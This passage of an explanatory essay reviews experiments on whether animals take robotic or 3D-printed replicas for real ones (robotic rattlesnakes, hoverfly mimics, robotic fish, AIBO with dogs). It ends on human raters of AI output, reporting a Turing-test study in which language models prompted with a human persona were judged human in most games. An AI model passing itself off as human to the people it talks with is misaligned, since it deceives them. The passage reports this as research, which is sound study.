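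Da Cunha and colleagues acknowledge three problems with their experiment. They always ran the trials in the same order to keep fear of the rattle from carrying over into the milder trials, so some of the extra fear in the last trial could be built-up stress. The scorers needed the sound to judge the videos, so they knew when the robot was rattling. And the animals may simply have disliked a strange object that made a strange noise.

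These problems mostly affect the comparison between trials. Every species went through the same trials in the same order, so stress or novelty would explain the difference between the two groups only if one group were more easily startled to begin with. The groups behaved alike in the food-only trial, but nothing in that trial would have startled them. A harmless object with an equally loud and unfamiliar buzz would have been a better check. If the species from rattlesnake country also reacted more strongly to that object, their reaction would have little to do with snakes.

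The statistics behind the group difference are also odd. The estimated effect is 0.59 on a log-odds scale, so sharing rattlesnakes' range multiplies the odds of a stronger reaction by about 1.8. The reported standard error is 0.001. With one to seven animals per species, a standard error of a few tenths would be more usual, and a figure hundreds of times smaller suggests that the software failed to fit the model properly. With an ordinary standard error, the difference might not be statistically significant.

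Even if the difference is real, the argument that it is inherited depends on the animals having spent most or all of their lives in captivity, and some may have had early experience outside it. It's also unclear which part of the display the animals recognised, since the team never played the rattle without the snake. Burrowing owls defend themselves with a hiss that resembles a rattle, so the sound alone may be enough for some receivers.

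### People standing in for birds

Hoverflies are harmless, but many look somewhat like wasps or bees, and predators that avoid stinging insects may avoid them too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. To people, a lot of these hoverflies look like poor copies, and the poor copies are often more common than the good ones, even though one would expect natural selection to have improved them. One possible explanation is that they look poor only to people. This is the eye-of-the-beholder hypothesis, named after a two-page comment on an experiment with pigeons.

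In that experiment, reported in *Imperfect Mimicry* (Dittrich and colleagues, 1993), pigeons learned to tell photographs of wasps from photographs of flies that don't mimic anything. The researchers then showed them photographs of various hoverflies and used the pigeons' pecking to rank the hoverflies by similarity to a wasp. The pigeons' ranking was broadly the same as people's, but they treated the two most common hoverflies as very similar to wasps, although to people both look like "decidedly poor mimics". A small increase in resemblance could also greatly increase how wasp-like an insect seemed to the birds.

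Cuthill and Bennett (1993), in *Mimicry and the Eye of the Beholder*, pointed out that the pigeons had been looking at colour slides designed for human vision. Birds see colour differently, and most can see ultraviolet, which the slides left out. This was a good reason not to treat the slides as equivalent to real insects. But because the slides had no ultraviolet markings, the pigeons' disagreement with people must have come from how their eyes handled the colours that were there, or from what they had learned to look for.

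In *Hoverflies are imperfect mimics of wasp colouration*, Taylor, Reader and Gilbert (2016) measured the light reflected by real hoverflies and wasps. They found very little ultraviolet and no colour boundaries that people can't see. They then calculated how the colours would look to people and birds. The differences between hoverflies and wasps were slightly clearer to people, but a bird could distinguish the two in almost all cases. Colours that people can't see therefore don't generally explain why poor mimics survive. The calculation gives the limit of what a bird's eye can do, and a bird chasing an insect through leaves may do much worse.

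A predator may also see the insect from a different angle than people, who usually judge hoverflies from above, as they appear in books. A spider may see one from below, and a bird may catch one from the side. Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry*, photographed ten insect species from nine angles and used the pictures in an online survey that drew 146 responses. Each participant saw every insect from only one angle and had to say whether it was a bee or, in another set of pictures, a wasp. Participants had no time limit and were told after each answer whether they were right.

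People's judgments depended on their viewing angle and experience. The effect of angle varied by species. People mistook one hoverfly, *Eristalis tenax*, for a honeybee between 20% and 40% of the time, depending on the angle, but for a close relative, *Eristalis pertinax*, the angle made only a modest difference. Averaged over all the insects, accuracy was between 84% and 85% whether people saw the back, the belly or the side, so the effect was visible only when species were examined separately. Participants also improved with practice, from about 81% on their first five pictures to 86% on their last five.

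Baker and colleagues defend using people as stand-ins for predators on the grounds that people are easy to recruit in large numbers, rely on sight as birds do, and judge mimicry in ways that correlate with birds' judgments. This is a reasonable case for using people to find out whether viewing angle could matter, but a weaker one for using them to decide which hoverflies deceive birds.

A high correlation can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that people and birds each rank twenty hoverflies from best mimic to worst, and agree about the order of eighteen of them. People rank the other two 15th and 16th, but birds rank them first and second. The rank correlation is 0.66, which many researchers would consider strong. If those two species are the most common, as they were in the pigeon experiment, people could be wrong about a large share of the hoverflies that birds meet. Birds and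 people might also agree perfectly on the order but disagree about how close a copy must be to work.

### Printed insects between fly and wasp

*Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested predators directly. The team scanned real flies and wasps, blended the scans by computer and printed the results in colour, which gave them a series of models that changed in steps from fly to wasp. They could not have used living hoverflies for this, because hoverflies differ from wasps in many ways at once and most of the intermediate forms don't exist.

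The team showed the prints to wild great tits 3,071 times in a wood near Cambridge. After about ten days, the birds could tell every mimic from the wasp. They were better at using colour and size than pattern and shape. Insects that resembled more than one stinging species got no special protection, which counts against the idea that poor mimics are compromises between several originals.

Other predators were much easier to fool. Mantises and crab spiders treated a print halfway between fly and wasp as they treated a wasp. Jumping spiders did so only when the print was about three-quarters wasp. A halfway copy therefore works well on a mantis but poorly on a practised great tit. Another possible explanation for why poor mimics survive is that some of their predators are easily fooled, even though birds can learn not to be. How much this helps a hoverfly depends on which predators live around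 it and how many hoverflies each catches.

The prints were copies too, so the team checked them against real insects. The birds could tell some prints from real insects, but they still applied what they had learned about one to the other. Those prints were not indistinguishable from insects by the strict definition, but they were good enough for an experiment on how birds sort wasps from flies. A flaw shared by all the prints would matter little, since the birds were comparing one print with another. A flaw that was more obvious at one end of the series would matter more, because it would give the birds a cue that real hoverflies lack.

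Taylor and colleagues caution that the great tits and mantises also differed in their training and in the consequences of a mistake, so the birds' better performance doesn't establish that they have better eyes or brains for the task. The birds had ten days' practice, which gave them an advantage unrelated to their eyesight.

### Telling the explanations apart

As with the small bird and the wooden hawk, the cost of a mistake can separate two predators that see and know exactly the same things. Suppose a predator thinks there is a probability p that the insect in front of it is a wasp. A harmless insect is a meal worth b, and attacking a wasp does harm c. Attacking is worthwhile on average when

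(1 − p)b > pc, which is the same as p < b/(b + c).

If a sting is as bad for a predator as a meal is good, the predator should attack whenever the chance of a wasp is below 50%. A predator for which a sting is nine times as bad should attack only when the chance is below 10%. If both predators are 30% sure that a half-wasp is a wasp, the first will eat it and the second will leave it alone.

Live squirrels also respond to how much danger a snake poses. Adults are resistant to rattlesnake venom but their pups are not, and Joshi and colleagues note that mothers with vulnerable pups are especially likely to confront a snake. These mothers presumably see and smell the snake as well as other adults do. Squirrels listen to the rattle, which is faster when the snake is warm and able to strike quickly. Blumstein reports that they go closer to a cold snake than to a warm one.

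Each explanation predicts that a different change should affect the disagreement.

| Possible reason for the disagreement | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver senses a cue that the other can't | Block or remove the cue | The receivers stop disagreeing |
| They have learned different things | Give both the same practice with the same replicas | The disagreement shrinks |
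| A mistake costs them different amounts | Change the reward or the penalty and leave the replica alone | They accept more or fewer replicas, but can tell them apart as well as before |

The experiment with clear spheres over the robotic frogs' throats is the first kind of test. The spheres removed only the echo, without changing the bats' training or appetite, so the bats must have lost their preference because that cue was missing. The great tits' ten days with the prints are closer to the second kind, but a fair comparison would need mantises and spiders with equivalent practice. Practice might not change an inherited response, which is one reason to test animals that have never encountered the real thing, as Da Cunha and colleagues tried to do.

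The squirrel, molly and zoo experiments did not vary how much the animals stood to gain or lose. At the zoo, the researchers chose a food reward to suit each species but did not measure how much each animal wanted it. A hungry animal gives up more by fleeing than a well-fed one, so two species that are equally afraid of a rattle could get different scores. Offering the same animals a better or worse meal beside the robot would show how much of the difference was due to appetite.

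## What does longer interaction reveal that a short look does not?

Repeated looks at a replica average out noise, but a longer encounter also shows how the replica's movements follow one another and what it does when a live animal turns away, neither of which is visible in a single look.

Researchers can test how well they have copied an animal's behaviour by comparing statistics from recordings, showing the recordings to viewers, or letting a live animal interact with the copy. Statistics alone can mislead, because different sets of rules can produce the same collective movements, as Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*.

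### Comparing recordings

In *Quantifying the biomimicry gap in biohybrid robot-fish pairs*, Papaspyros, Theraulaz and colleagues (2024) studied rummy-nose tetras, small fish that swim close together. They recorded about 11 hours of live pairs in a round tank 50 cm across, and another 11 hours of a live fish with a robotic lure. A neural network trained on earlier recordings of live pairs steered the lure in closed loop, adjusting to the fish. The team also simulated 16 hours of two fish, both controlled by the network.

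The biomimicry gap is the overall difference between live pairs and robot-fish pairs. It may arise because the network models fish behavior inaccurately, the lure doesn't look enough like a fish, or the robot doesn't move as instructed.

Six of their nine measures describe a single instant: a fish's speed, its distance from the wall, its heading relative to the wall, the distance between the two fish, the difference between their headings, and the direction in which each sees the other. For each measure, the team compared the distributions from two sets of recordings using the Hellinger distance, which they define as

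H = 1 − ∫ √(F(x) G(x)) dx,

where F and G are the two distributions. H is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Statisticians usually give that name to the square root of this quantity, so the team's figures look smaller than they would in many other papers.

Live pairs also differ from one another. When the researchers split their 14 live-pair experiments at random into two groups, H between the groups averaged 0.10 over the six measures, compared with 0.20 between live pairs and robot-fish pairs. For speed alone, the figures were 0.07 and 0.18. The robot-fish pairs swam about 20% slower than live pairs, and the live fish in them slowed down as much as the robot did. The largest difference was in heading (H = 0.30). Two live fish typically pointed 27 degrees apart, while the fish and the robot pointed 59 degrees apart.

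The distinguishing advantage must lie between H and √(H(2 − H)). An observer who gets one speed reading and uses the best rule to say which kind of pair it came from would be right between 59% and 79% of the time.

The 0.10 baseline is slightly high because each group contains only some of the experiments, which makes it noisier than the full set. When the team retrained the network on the new recordings, simulated pairs scored 0.08 against live ones. Scoring below the baseline does not mean that the simulated pairs resembled live fish more closely than live fish resemble each other. The team did not test the retrained network on the robot.

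A copy could match all six distributions and still get the order of events wrong. Shuffling the frames of a fish film, for example, doesn't change how often each speed or distance occurs, but the result doesn't look like swimming. The other three measures therefore track change over time: how far a fish gets from where it was, how long it keeps its velocity, and how long it keeps its angle to the wall. To measure how long the angle lasts, the team averaged the cosine of its change after a given delay, which is 1 if the angle stays the same. After 30 seconds, this average was still about 0.35 for live pairs but only 0.1 for robot-fish pairs. For simulated pairs, it had dropped to about zero within 15 seconds. A ten-second clip could not have shown the difference between live and simulated fish at 30 seconds.

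### Showing recordings to viewers

Viewers can notice differences that researchers didn't think to measure. In *A Turing test for collective motion*, Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter (2015) built a model of shoaling fish that matched live shoals in how well the fish lined up and how close they kept to their neighbours. They then made an online game that showed a real shoal and a simulated one side by side, each as ten moving dots. Players had to pick the real shoal in each of six pairs.

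A group of 18 researchers who study collective motion could identify the real shoals on their first attempt. Among 1,775 members of the public, scores of 0 and 6 were much more common than guessing would produce (about 3% of guessers would get one or the other). A player who gets every pair wrong may see the difference as clearly as one who gets every pair right, but not know which shoal is real. The 119 people who played again did better the second time. Players with perfect scores often said they had looked at how smoothly the dots moved and how the group was arranged.

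*A Turing test for crowds* (Webster and Amos, 2020) found much the same with films of human crowds. Students who saw real and simulated crowds side by side could reliably tell them apart, but could not say which were real. They seemed to have an idealised view of how crowds move. The distinguishing advantage describes an observer who knows what both the copy and the reference look like. These students knew too little about the reference, even though it was their own species.

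*Simulating individual movement in fish* (Pike and Burman, 2023) let live sticklebacks approach either of two animated sticklebacks. They took about 11 seconds on average to choose. They showed no preference between an animation that followed a real fish's path and one that followed a path from a model, but they preferred the model's path to one that people found unnaturally stilted. The reported statistics imply that 32 fish took part in each comparison, splitting 17 to 15 in the first and 25 to 7 in the second. The second result shows that the fish responded to movement, but the first is weak evidence that the model's path was as good as a real one. If 65% of sticklebacks preferred real movement, a test with 32 fish would miss that preference about three times in four. An 11-second choice also can't show whether a fish would have lost interest later.

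*Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) used computer programs as the viewers. Programs called classifiers had to distinguish robots in a swarm from models that imitated them, using only ten seconds of an individual's speed and turning rate. Classifiers were rewarded for correct answers and models for being mistaken for robots, and the best of each were used to breed new versions. After 1,000 rounds, the models had closely recovered the robots' rules. A conventional method, which minimised the squared difference between the movements of model and robot, failed to do so. Robots in a swarm do different things at any moment, so minimising squared error favours a model that stays near their average, even if no robot moves that way.

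The contest did not always produce good classifiers. Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on 14,641 imitations, spread evenly over the possible rules. The classifier that scored best in the contest usually got between 62% and 80% right, while the best one in the whole population got more than 95%. Late in the contest the imitations had become very similar, so the winning classifiers were often specialized to catch those and did poorly on others.

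### Letting the observer act

An observer who can interact with an agent can draw out behavior that a recording may not contain. In *Generalizing GANs*, Groß, Gu and colleagues (2017) let classifiers do this in two simulations. In one, an agent moved at one of several speeds, depending on a stimulus that was either high or low. Whenever it reached a higher speed, it fell back at once unless the stimulus switched immediately. Classifiers that controlled the stimulus learned to time the switches so that the agent reached every speed. A stimulus that changed at random had only a one-in-ten chance of switching at the right moment. The researchers recovered all the agent's rules accurately only when the classifiers controlled the stimulus.

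In the other simulation, a classifier drove a small wheeled robot among obstacles and had to decide whether its eight distance sensors were in the right places. The classifiers were correct in 69.45% of 2,000 trials. When the researchers replayed the same movements regardless of what the sensors picked up, accuracy dropped to 58.6%, and the classifiers' advantage fell from 0.39 to 0.17.

Every trial lasted ten seconds, so the difference came from being able to react, not from having more time. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of interaction, because these classifiers had learned while steering and had no practice with replays. Being free to act can't make an ideal observer worse, though, since it could always follow the best fixed script.

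Interaction can expose errors in a model of a live animal even when the model fits recordings very well. For *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish* (2026), Escobedo, Reynaud and colleagues filmed pairs of rummy-nose tetras in a bowl for 16 hours and modelled how each fish responds to the wall, the water surface and its partner. Two simulated fish closely matched the recordings in speed, spacing and the time between U-turns. The researchers then projected a virtual fish onto the wall of the bowl, where it responded to one live fish in real time.

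Alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the two fish's headings, which is 1 if they always point the same way and about 0 if their headings are unrelated. It was 0.59 for two live fish but 0.03 for a live fish and its virtual partner. The live fish typically swam at about 8 cm per second instead of 5 and turned more sharply, and the virtual fish couldn't keep up. Live pairs had rarely swum that fast, so the model could fit the recordings without being accurate at higher speeds.

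It isn't clear why the live fish sped up. Escobedo and colleagues suspect that the projection brightened the bowl, although they describe the lighting as identical in both kinds of trial. Doubling the virtual fish's speed setting raised alignment to 0.29. Making it also ignore the live fish raised alignment to 0.35, though the two swam farther apart. The virtual fish now rarely made U-turns, which made it easy to follow, so the higher alignment doesn't mean that an unresponsive partner is more realistic.

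### Four models of a guppy

In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) used live interaction to rank four models of how a guppy swims. In the simplest, the fish heads for its nearest companion at a constant speed. In the zone model, it avoids a companion that is very close, lines up with one a little farther off, and approaches one that is farther still. In the force model, it adjusts its speed and direction to keep a preferred distance. The last model is a neural network trained on recordings of live guppies.

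For each model, the researchers trained a robot controller in simulation, rewarding it whenever the simulated fish entered a target area, so each controller learned whatever tactics worked on its own model. They then used each controller to steer a robotic guppy, from the same system as the glass-eyed replica, and tried to lead live guppies back and forth between two targets. Each controller had 18 trials of 15 minutes. If a model is accurate, live guppies should reach about as many targets as the simulated ones did.

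The team measured the gap between simulation and reality with the Wasserstein distance. With 18 trials of each, this means sorting both sets of scores from lowest to highest, pairing them in order and averaging the differences.

| Model behind the controller | Targets per trial, simulated fish | Targets per trial, live fish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for nearest companion | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
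| Zones | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Neural network | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

The controller trained on the force model led live guppies to the most targets, but in simulation it had led fish to more than twice as many. The neural network got the average almost right, so most of its gap with the live results comes from variation between trials. Some live guppies followed the robot closely and others didn't, whereas the simulated fish all behaved much alike.

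The size of the gap partly depends on how many targets the simulated fish reach. Even if live guppies had reached none, the neural network's gap would have been only about 12. Measuring the shortfall as a percentage avoids this problem. The network still ranks first, but the two worst models swap places, with shortfalls of 84% for the simplest model and 86% for the zone model.

A large gap might also mean that the controllers were erratic, so Hocke and colleagues ran every controller with every model in simulation. The gap was at most 1.22 when a controller ran with the model it had trained on, and between 7.90 and 47.54 when it ran with a different one. The gap is therefore close to zero when the model is right. Even the neural network was noticeably wrong about live guppies, since its gap of 7.8 was about as large as the smallest gap between two different models.

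The ranking changed on some other measures. The simplest model did well on how quickly the distance between fish and robot changed, but only by coincidence. Its controller had learned to go straight to the target and wait there, which produced realistic figures. The zone model did badly on the same measure because its fish changed behaviour abruptly at the edge of each zone. The force model did well on several measures, possibly because of its random turning, but badly on turning itself. The order averaged over nine such measures was the same as for targets reached.

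Hocke and colleagues argue that live trials expose errors that comparisons of recordings can miss. Their experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because they didn't also rank the four models on recordings alone. Some of the errors they found, such as constant speed and a lack of long pauses, would be easy to spot in a recording. They didn't tune the zone and force models to guppies, so the poor results don't count against such models in general.

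### Responses that change over time

Longer trials can also show a response fading. The rate at which live guppies reached targets fell by about 2.6% a minute, or roughly 30% between the first minute and the last. The simulated fish showed no such decline.

In 86 ten-minute trials, Landgraf, Moenck and colleagues (2020), in *Socially competent robots*, saw following decline more steeply. Periods of following that began in the first three minutes made up 74% of the time guppies spent following the robot. This figure overstates the decline somewhat, because a period that starts early has more time to run. The guppies also avoided the robot less as the trials went on, so they may have lost interest in it more than they came to fear it.

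Some of the robots in these trials adapted to the fish. If a guppy kept moving away, the robot approached it more slowly and less directly the next time. In a typical trial, guppies followed an adaptive robot for 53 seconds at a time, compared with 3 seconds for a robot that always approached in the same way. In another experiment, they followed the adaptive robot for 24 seconds and a robot that varied its approach at random for 7 seconds, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17). Some of the benefit may therefore come from varying the approach rather than from responding to the fish.

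The guppies' interest in the robot may have faded through habituation, which is when an animal responds less and less to something it meets repeatedly, rather than because they had detected that it wasn't a real fish. They might tire of a live companion just as quickly. Neither experiment compared the decline with what happens when two live guppies spend the same time together. An acceptance score from the tenth minute with a robot should be compared with one from the tenth minute with a live fish.

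Repetition can also strengthen a response. Van Havermaet, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Fish adapt and dynamically avoid an approaching robotic fish across repeated exposures*, had a robotic guppy repeatedly swim straight at each of five live guppies for 10 to 16 minutes. The researchers analyzed 88 approaches that ended in a single clear encounter. With each successive trial, the odds that a guppy was already avoiding the robot before it arrived rose by about 23%. Each trial lasted about ten seconds, so no single trial could have revealed this increase.

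Guppies had readily followed this kind of replica in other experiments, so these fish were probably reacting to how it approached rather than how it looked. Van Havermaet and colleagues had no live guppy that behaved the same way for comparison. The fish may have learned that the robot was not a guppy, or learned to avoid a guppy that kept charging at them.

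## Does an animal that responds to a robot take it for a real one?

Biologists often describe an animal that responds to a robot as fooled, even when its behaviour doesn't reveal what it took the robot for, as with the guppies that learned to avoid a charging robot. Patricelli, for example, contrasts playback experiments with research that doesn't involve "fooling animals into interacting with robots".

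When we say a replica fooled an animal, we infer from the animal's behaviour that it couldn't tell the replica from a live animal, and from this that it took the replica for a live one. Either inference can be wrong. An animal can sense a difference without showing it in its behaviour. The great tits that could tell some printed insects from real ones still applied the same lessons to both. And an animal that can't tell a copy from the original may have no view about what either of them is. A newly hatched gull chick that pecks at a red spot on a beak may be responding to the spot, regardless of whose beak it is.

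### Copies that work better than the original

Tinbergen also offered herring gull chicks a thin red rod with white bands near the tip. To a person, the rod looks much less like a parent's beak than a realistic model of a gull's head does, but the chicks pecked at the rod more. Oystercatchers will try to sit on a dummy egg far larger than their own. Ethologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an exaggerated copy that draws a stronger response than the real thing.

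A chick that pecks more at the rod than at a gull's head can tell the two apart and prefers the copy. On the acceptance scale, where a live animal scores 1, the rod would score above 1, while a perfect copy would score exactly 1. So if an animal responds more strongly to a copy than to the real animal, that is evidence against a perfect match.

Even a score of exactly 1 can be an accident. Suppose an oversized red patch on a replica raises a chick's pecking by half, and the lack of a parent's call lowers it by a third. The two errors cancel, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, and the chick pecks at the replica as much as it would at a parent. An experimenter would discover this only by correcting one error at a time.

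In *ScienceShot*, under the headline "Robot Fish Fools Its Companions", Perkins (2012) describes a robotic zebrafish five times as long as an adult zebrafish, with the plump shape of a female full of eggs, bright blue stripes and a beating tail. Live zebrafish stayed near it. But *Selective effects of conspecific movement on social preference in zebrafish* notes that zebrafish do not prefer this robot to live fish and don't appear to recognise it as one of their own.

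### When a mistake costs little

Patricelli's own robot was a metal frame covered with the skin of a real female bowerbird. It could fluff its feathers, turn its head and crouch, which is how a female shows a male that she is ready to mate. Males courted it and tried to mate with it. In Discover's *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?*, Patricelli's adviser Gerald Borgia was asked what this implies about how bowerbirds see the world. He replied, "Sperm is cheap," presumably meaning that a male loses little by trying to mate with a fake.

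A male bowerbird faces the same kind of trade-off as a predator deciding whether to attack a possible wasp. If a mating benefits him 19 times as much as a wasted display harms him, he should court whenever the chance that the female is real is above 5%. He could be 90% sure that she is a fake and still court her just as he would a real one.

Putting a live female beside the robot would test this. If males abandoned the robot at once, that would show they could tell the difference. They might have courted the robot earlier only because no live female was available.

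### Curiosity or company

An animal may also approach or avoid a robot because it is unfamiliar. The zoo animals that reacted to the robotic rattlesnake, for example, may have feared a strange object rather than a snake.

In *How different is a 3D-printed replica from a conspecific*, Ruberto, Polverino and Porfiri tested zebrafish with a live fish behind one-way glass and, separately, with a printed replica that moved along realistic paths. A third test measured how strongly each fish sought shelter when frightened. On average, the zebrafish preferred the live fish and the replica equally, and the researchers concluded that zebrafish appraise the two in much the same way.

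Equal average times near the replica and the live companion do not show that individual fish treated the two alike. Suppose half the fish spend 80% of their time near the live companion and 60% near the replica, while the other half do the reverse. Both averages are 70%, although every fish treated the two differently. In the experiment, the fish keenest to seek shelter had the weakest preference for the replica. Timid fish may be less sociable, or bold fish may be readier to inspect an odd object. If timid fish also had a weaker preference for the live companion, sociability would be the simpler explanation. If they avoided only the replica, the fish would differ in how they saw it, and the equal averages would not reveal this.

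The live companion was also unusual because one-way glass kept it from seeing the test fish, so it couldn't react. This made the comparison with an unresponsive replica fair, but a live fish that could react might have been more attractive than either.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence against simple curiosity. In *Zebrafish response to a robotic replica in three dimensions*, Ruberto, Mwaffo and colleagues (2016) varied the replica's appearance and movement separately. Zebrafish were drawn to a realistic replica that moved in three dimensions, but not to the same replica standing still or to a transparent one that moved, according to Datteri's *The Logic of Interactive Biorobotics* (2020). All three were new to the fish, so novelty alone can't explain the attraction. But a transparent replica is hard to see, so a brightly coloured block moving along the same path would have been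 a stricter control.

The moving replica also made the fish swim faster and stay nearer the bottom of the tank, which researchers often interpret as a sign of anxiety in zebrafish. The fish may have been attracted and uneasy at the same time. A camera that looks straight down records a fish's horizontal distance from the replica but not its depth, so two different responses can look the same. *Three-dimensional scoring of zebrafish behavior unveils biological phenomena hidden by two-dimensional analyses* compares the two ways of tracking, with live fish and replicas as stimuli, and finds that two-dimensional tracking misses some of the fish's behavior.

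### Do sociable guppies stay sociable with a robot?

In *Using a robotic fish to investigate individual differences in social responsiveness* (2018), Bierbach, Landgraf and colleagues looked for a sign of social behaviour in the differences between individual guppies rather than in averages. Some guppies stay closer to companions than others do. If guppies treat the robot as a companion, those that stay closest to a live companion should also stay closest to the robot.

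Thirty females each spent about two minutes with each partner, in tests two days apart, and half met the robot first. The robot swam a zigzag path in open loop, meaning it did not respond to the fish. Repeatability, the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals, was 0.44 for the distance between the fish and its partner and 0.40 for how closely the fish matched its partner's speed and direction.

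With two tests per fish, repeatability works much like a correlation, so a guppy's distance from a live companion accounts for only about a fifth (0.44²) of the variation in its distance from the robot. But guppies are not very consistent even with the same partner. When 42 guppies met the robot three times in a second experiment, the repeatability of distance was 0.31. Behaviour with a live fish predicted behaviour with the robot at least as well as one meeting with the robot predicted another. This comparison is rough because the second experiment included males and used shorter trials.

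So a guppy's response to the robot reflects some stable trait that also appears in live company. That trait might not be sociability, since a sluggish fish will fall behind anything that moves and a bold one may approach anything. Testing the same guppies with a moving object that looks nothing like a fish would help, because their ranking should change if it depends on sociability. The repeatability calculation also ignores the average difference between partners, because the researchers first rescaled the scores to have the same mean and spread with each. If every guppy had responded half as strongly to the robot, the repeatability would have been the same.

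On average, guppies and the robot were farther apart than two live guppies, and their movements were less closely matched. Both measures depend on what each member of the pair does. Two live fish both work to stay together, but the robot did nothing to stay close, so the distance would have been greater and the matching weaker even if the guppies had behaved exactly as they do with a live companion. These differences therefore don't by themselves show that the guppies noticed something wrong. Bierbach and colleagues also attribute the weaker response to the robot's failure to react. They accept that curiosity may explain part of the decline over the three meetings in the second experiment, but regard the robot as a valid tool because the individual differences persisted.

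### Dogs and a robot dog

One experiment with dogs has led to opposite conclusions. In *Social behaviour of dogs encountering AIBO, an animal-like robot*, Kubinyi, Miklósi and colleagues (2004) tested 24 adult pet dogs and 16 aged four to five months. The dogs met one of four partners: Sony's robot dog AIBO, AIBO in a furry cover that smelled of puppy, a remote-controlled car or a two-month-old puppy. In the neutral situation, the dog and its partner spent a minute together in an enclosed space with the owner present. In the feeding situation, the partner arrived while the dog was eating.

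Dogs of both ages distinguished to some extent between living and non-living partners, but they responded significantly more to the furry AIBO than to the car. Discover writes that "the short answer is yes" to whether the dogs saw AIBO as another dog. FoAM's *dog meets dogbot*, a wiki entry on the same experiment, answers "no".

Dogs responded more strongly to AIBO than to the car, which was the control, but less strongly than to the puppy, which was the live baseline. The "yes" verdict rests on the first comparison and the "no" verdict on the second. The answer also changes with the measure and the situation. Discover reports that with no food around, the young dogs growled at the puppy and at AIBO, with or without fur, but not at the car. When there was meat to defend, dogs growled a little at the furry robot and much more at the puppy. Similar growling in one situation therefore didn't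 mean that dogs couldn't tell the robot from the puppy.

A Belgian shepherd growled at AIBO as it walked towards a plate of meat, and attacked when it kept coming. Ádám Miklósi, one of the researchers, takes such attacks as a sign that some dogs saw AIBO as more than a machine. That may be right, but a dog might attack anything that keeps approaching its food after a warning. Other dogs made a play gesture, waited a moment and gave up when AIBO didn't respond. When it moved again, they regained interest, and the same thing happened.

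Kubinyi and colleagues, quoted in *A dog reaction to an AIBO, an AIBO with fur* (Nova, 2007), wonder whether puppies raised only with AIBO would treat it as a social partner. If they did, they would have learned that company is like this, without mistaking AIBO for something else. An animal can therefore behave socially towards a robot without taking it for a real animal.

### From robots back to live animals

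Datteri, a philosopher of science, distinguishes two kinds of conclusion that researchers can draw from these experiments. A proximal conclusion is about how animals interact with robots, for example that zebrafish approach a replica with a certain look and movement. A distal conclusion is about how animals interact with each other, and it needs further assumptions.

Datteri's main example of a distal study used a robot covered in the skin of a dead starling. When the robot turned towards an empty compartment, a live starling nearby was more likely to look into that compartment through a window. The experimenters concluded that starlings recognise where other starlings are attending. Datteri argues that this follows only if the robot reproduces what a starling does when it looks at something. That is hard to verify in a bird with eyes on the sides of its head. The features that the experimenters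 did not vary, such as the robot's smell and sound, must also not have changed how the live bird reacted. Datteri adds that researchers should state the conditions in which they expect a conclusion to hold.

Both assumptions can hold even if the live starling did not mistake the robot for a starling. The robot's head turn only needs to have the same effect as a live companion's. Suppose a bird looks through the window 20% of the time when a robot faces away from the compartment and 30% when the robot faces towards it, while the figures for a live companion are 40% and 50%. The bird plainly treats the two differently, but the effect of gaze is ten percentage points with either, so an experiment with the robot would still measure it correctly.

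The method fails when a feature has a different effect on a robot than it has on a live animal. Live honeybee dancers are hot, but hive bees attacked the brass model when it was heated. It would be wrong to infer from these attacks that bees dislike warm dancers.

In a later article, *The creation of phenomena in interactive biorobotics*, Datteri (2021) argues that experiments of this kind don't explain social behaviour at all. They create phenomena in the philosopher Ian Hacking's sense, by establishing precise regularities that then need explaining. This seems too strict if an explanation can simply identify a cause. Finding that cockroaches gather around a scented robot and not an unscented one partly explains why they gather. But Datteri's point does apply to mistaken identity. "The fish approached because it took the replica for a fish" is a claim about what happens inside the fish,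 and it is supposed to explain the approach.

### What to report instead of "fooled"

In The Transmitter's *Robots marry natural neuroscience, experimental control to probe animal interactions*, Tim Landgraf, who works with the robotic guppies, says the rigour of the results depends on whether an animal believes what it sees. In the same article, the neuroscientist Steve Chang says it is unclear whether animals treat a robot as a social partner or a very special kind of non-social object.

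Many experiments can work whether or not the animal takes the robot for a real one. Patricelli used a robotic female to test whether male bowerbirds adjust their courtship to a female's signals. When the robot crouched more, males displayed more intensely, and the males that adjusted most to the robot also tended to be the most successful with real females in the wild. The males' behaviour towards the robot was therefore informative about their behaviour towards females, whatever they took the robot for.

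Acceptance alone doesn't show that an animal takes a replica for a real animal. To test that, the experimenter has to give the animal a reason to reveal any difference it notices, for instance by rewarding it for choosing the live animal over the replica. If it still can't learn to choose correctly after many trials, with new replicas and live animals so that it can't memorise individuals, that is much better evidence than acceptance that it can't tell them apart.

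In either case, a report should give the measure, the control and the live-animal baseline. For AIBO, that means reporting that dogs defending food growled a little at the furry robot and much more at a puppy, while young dogs with no food to defend growled at both but not at a toy car.

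## What do human raters of AI output notice and miss?

Researchers cannot ask a guppy what it takes a robot for, but they can ask human raters whether a person or an AI wrote an essay, whether an answer is correct, or which of two replies is better. Raters judge the first question by comparison with human writing and the other two by comparison with a correct or good answer. They differ greatly in skill at all three tasks.

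### Five minutes with a person and a machine

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, then pick the human. The players were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages.

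The AI systems included three language models, all since superseded, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s used to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The minimal prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, and includes results from a later experiment with a 15-minute limit.

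| System and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
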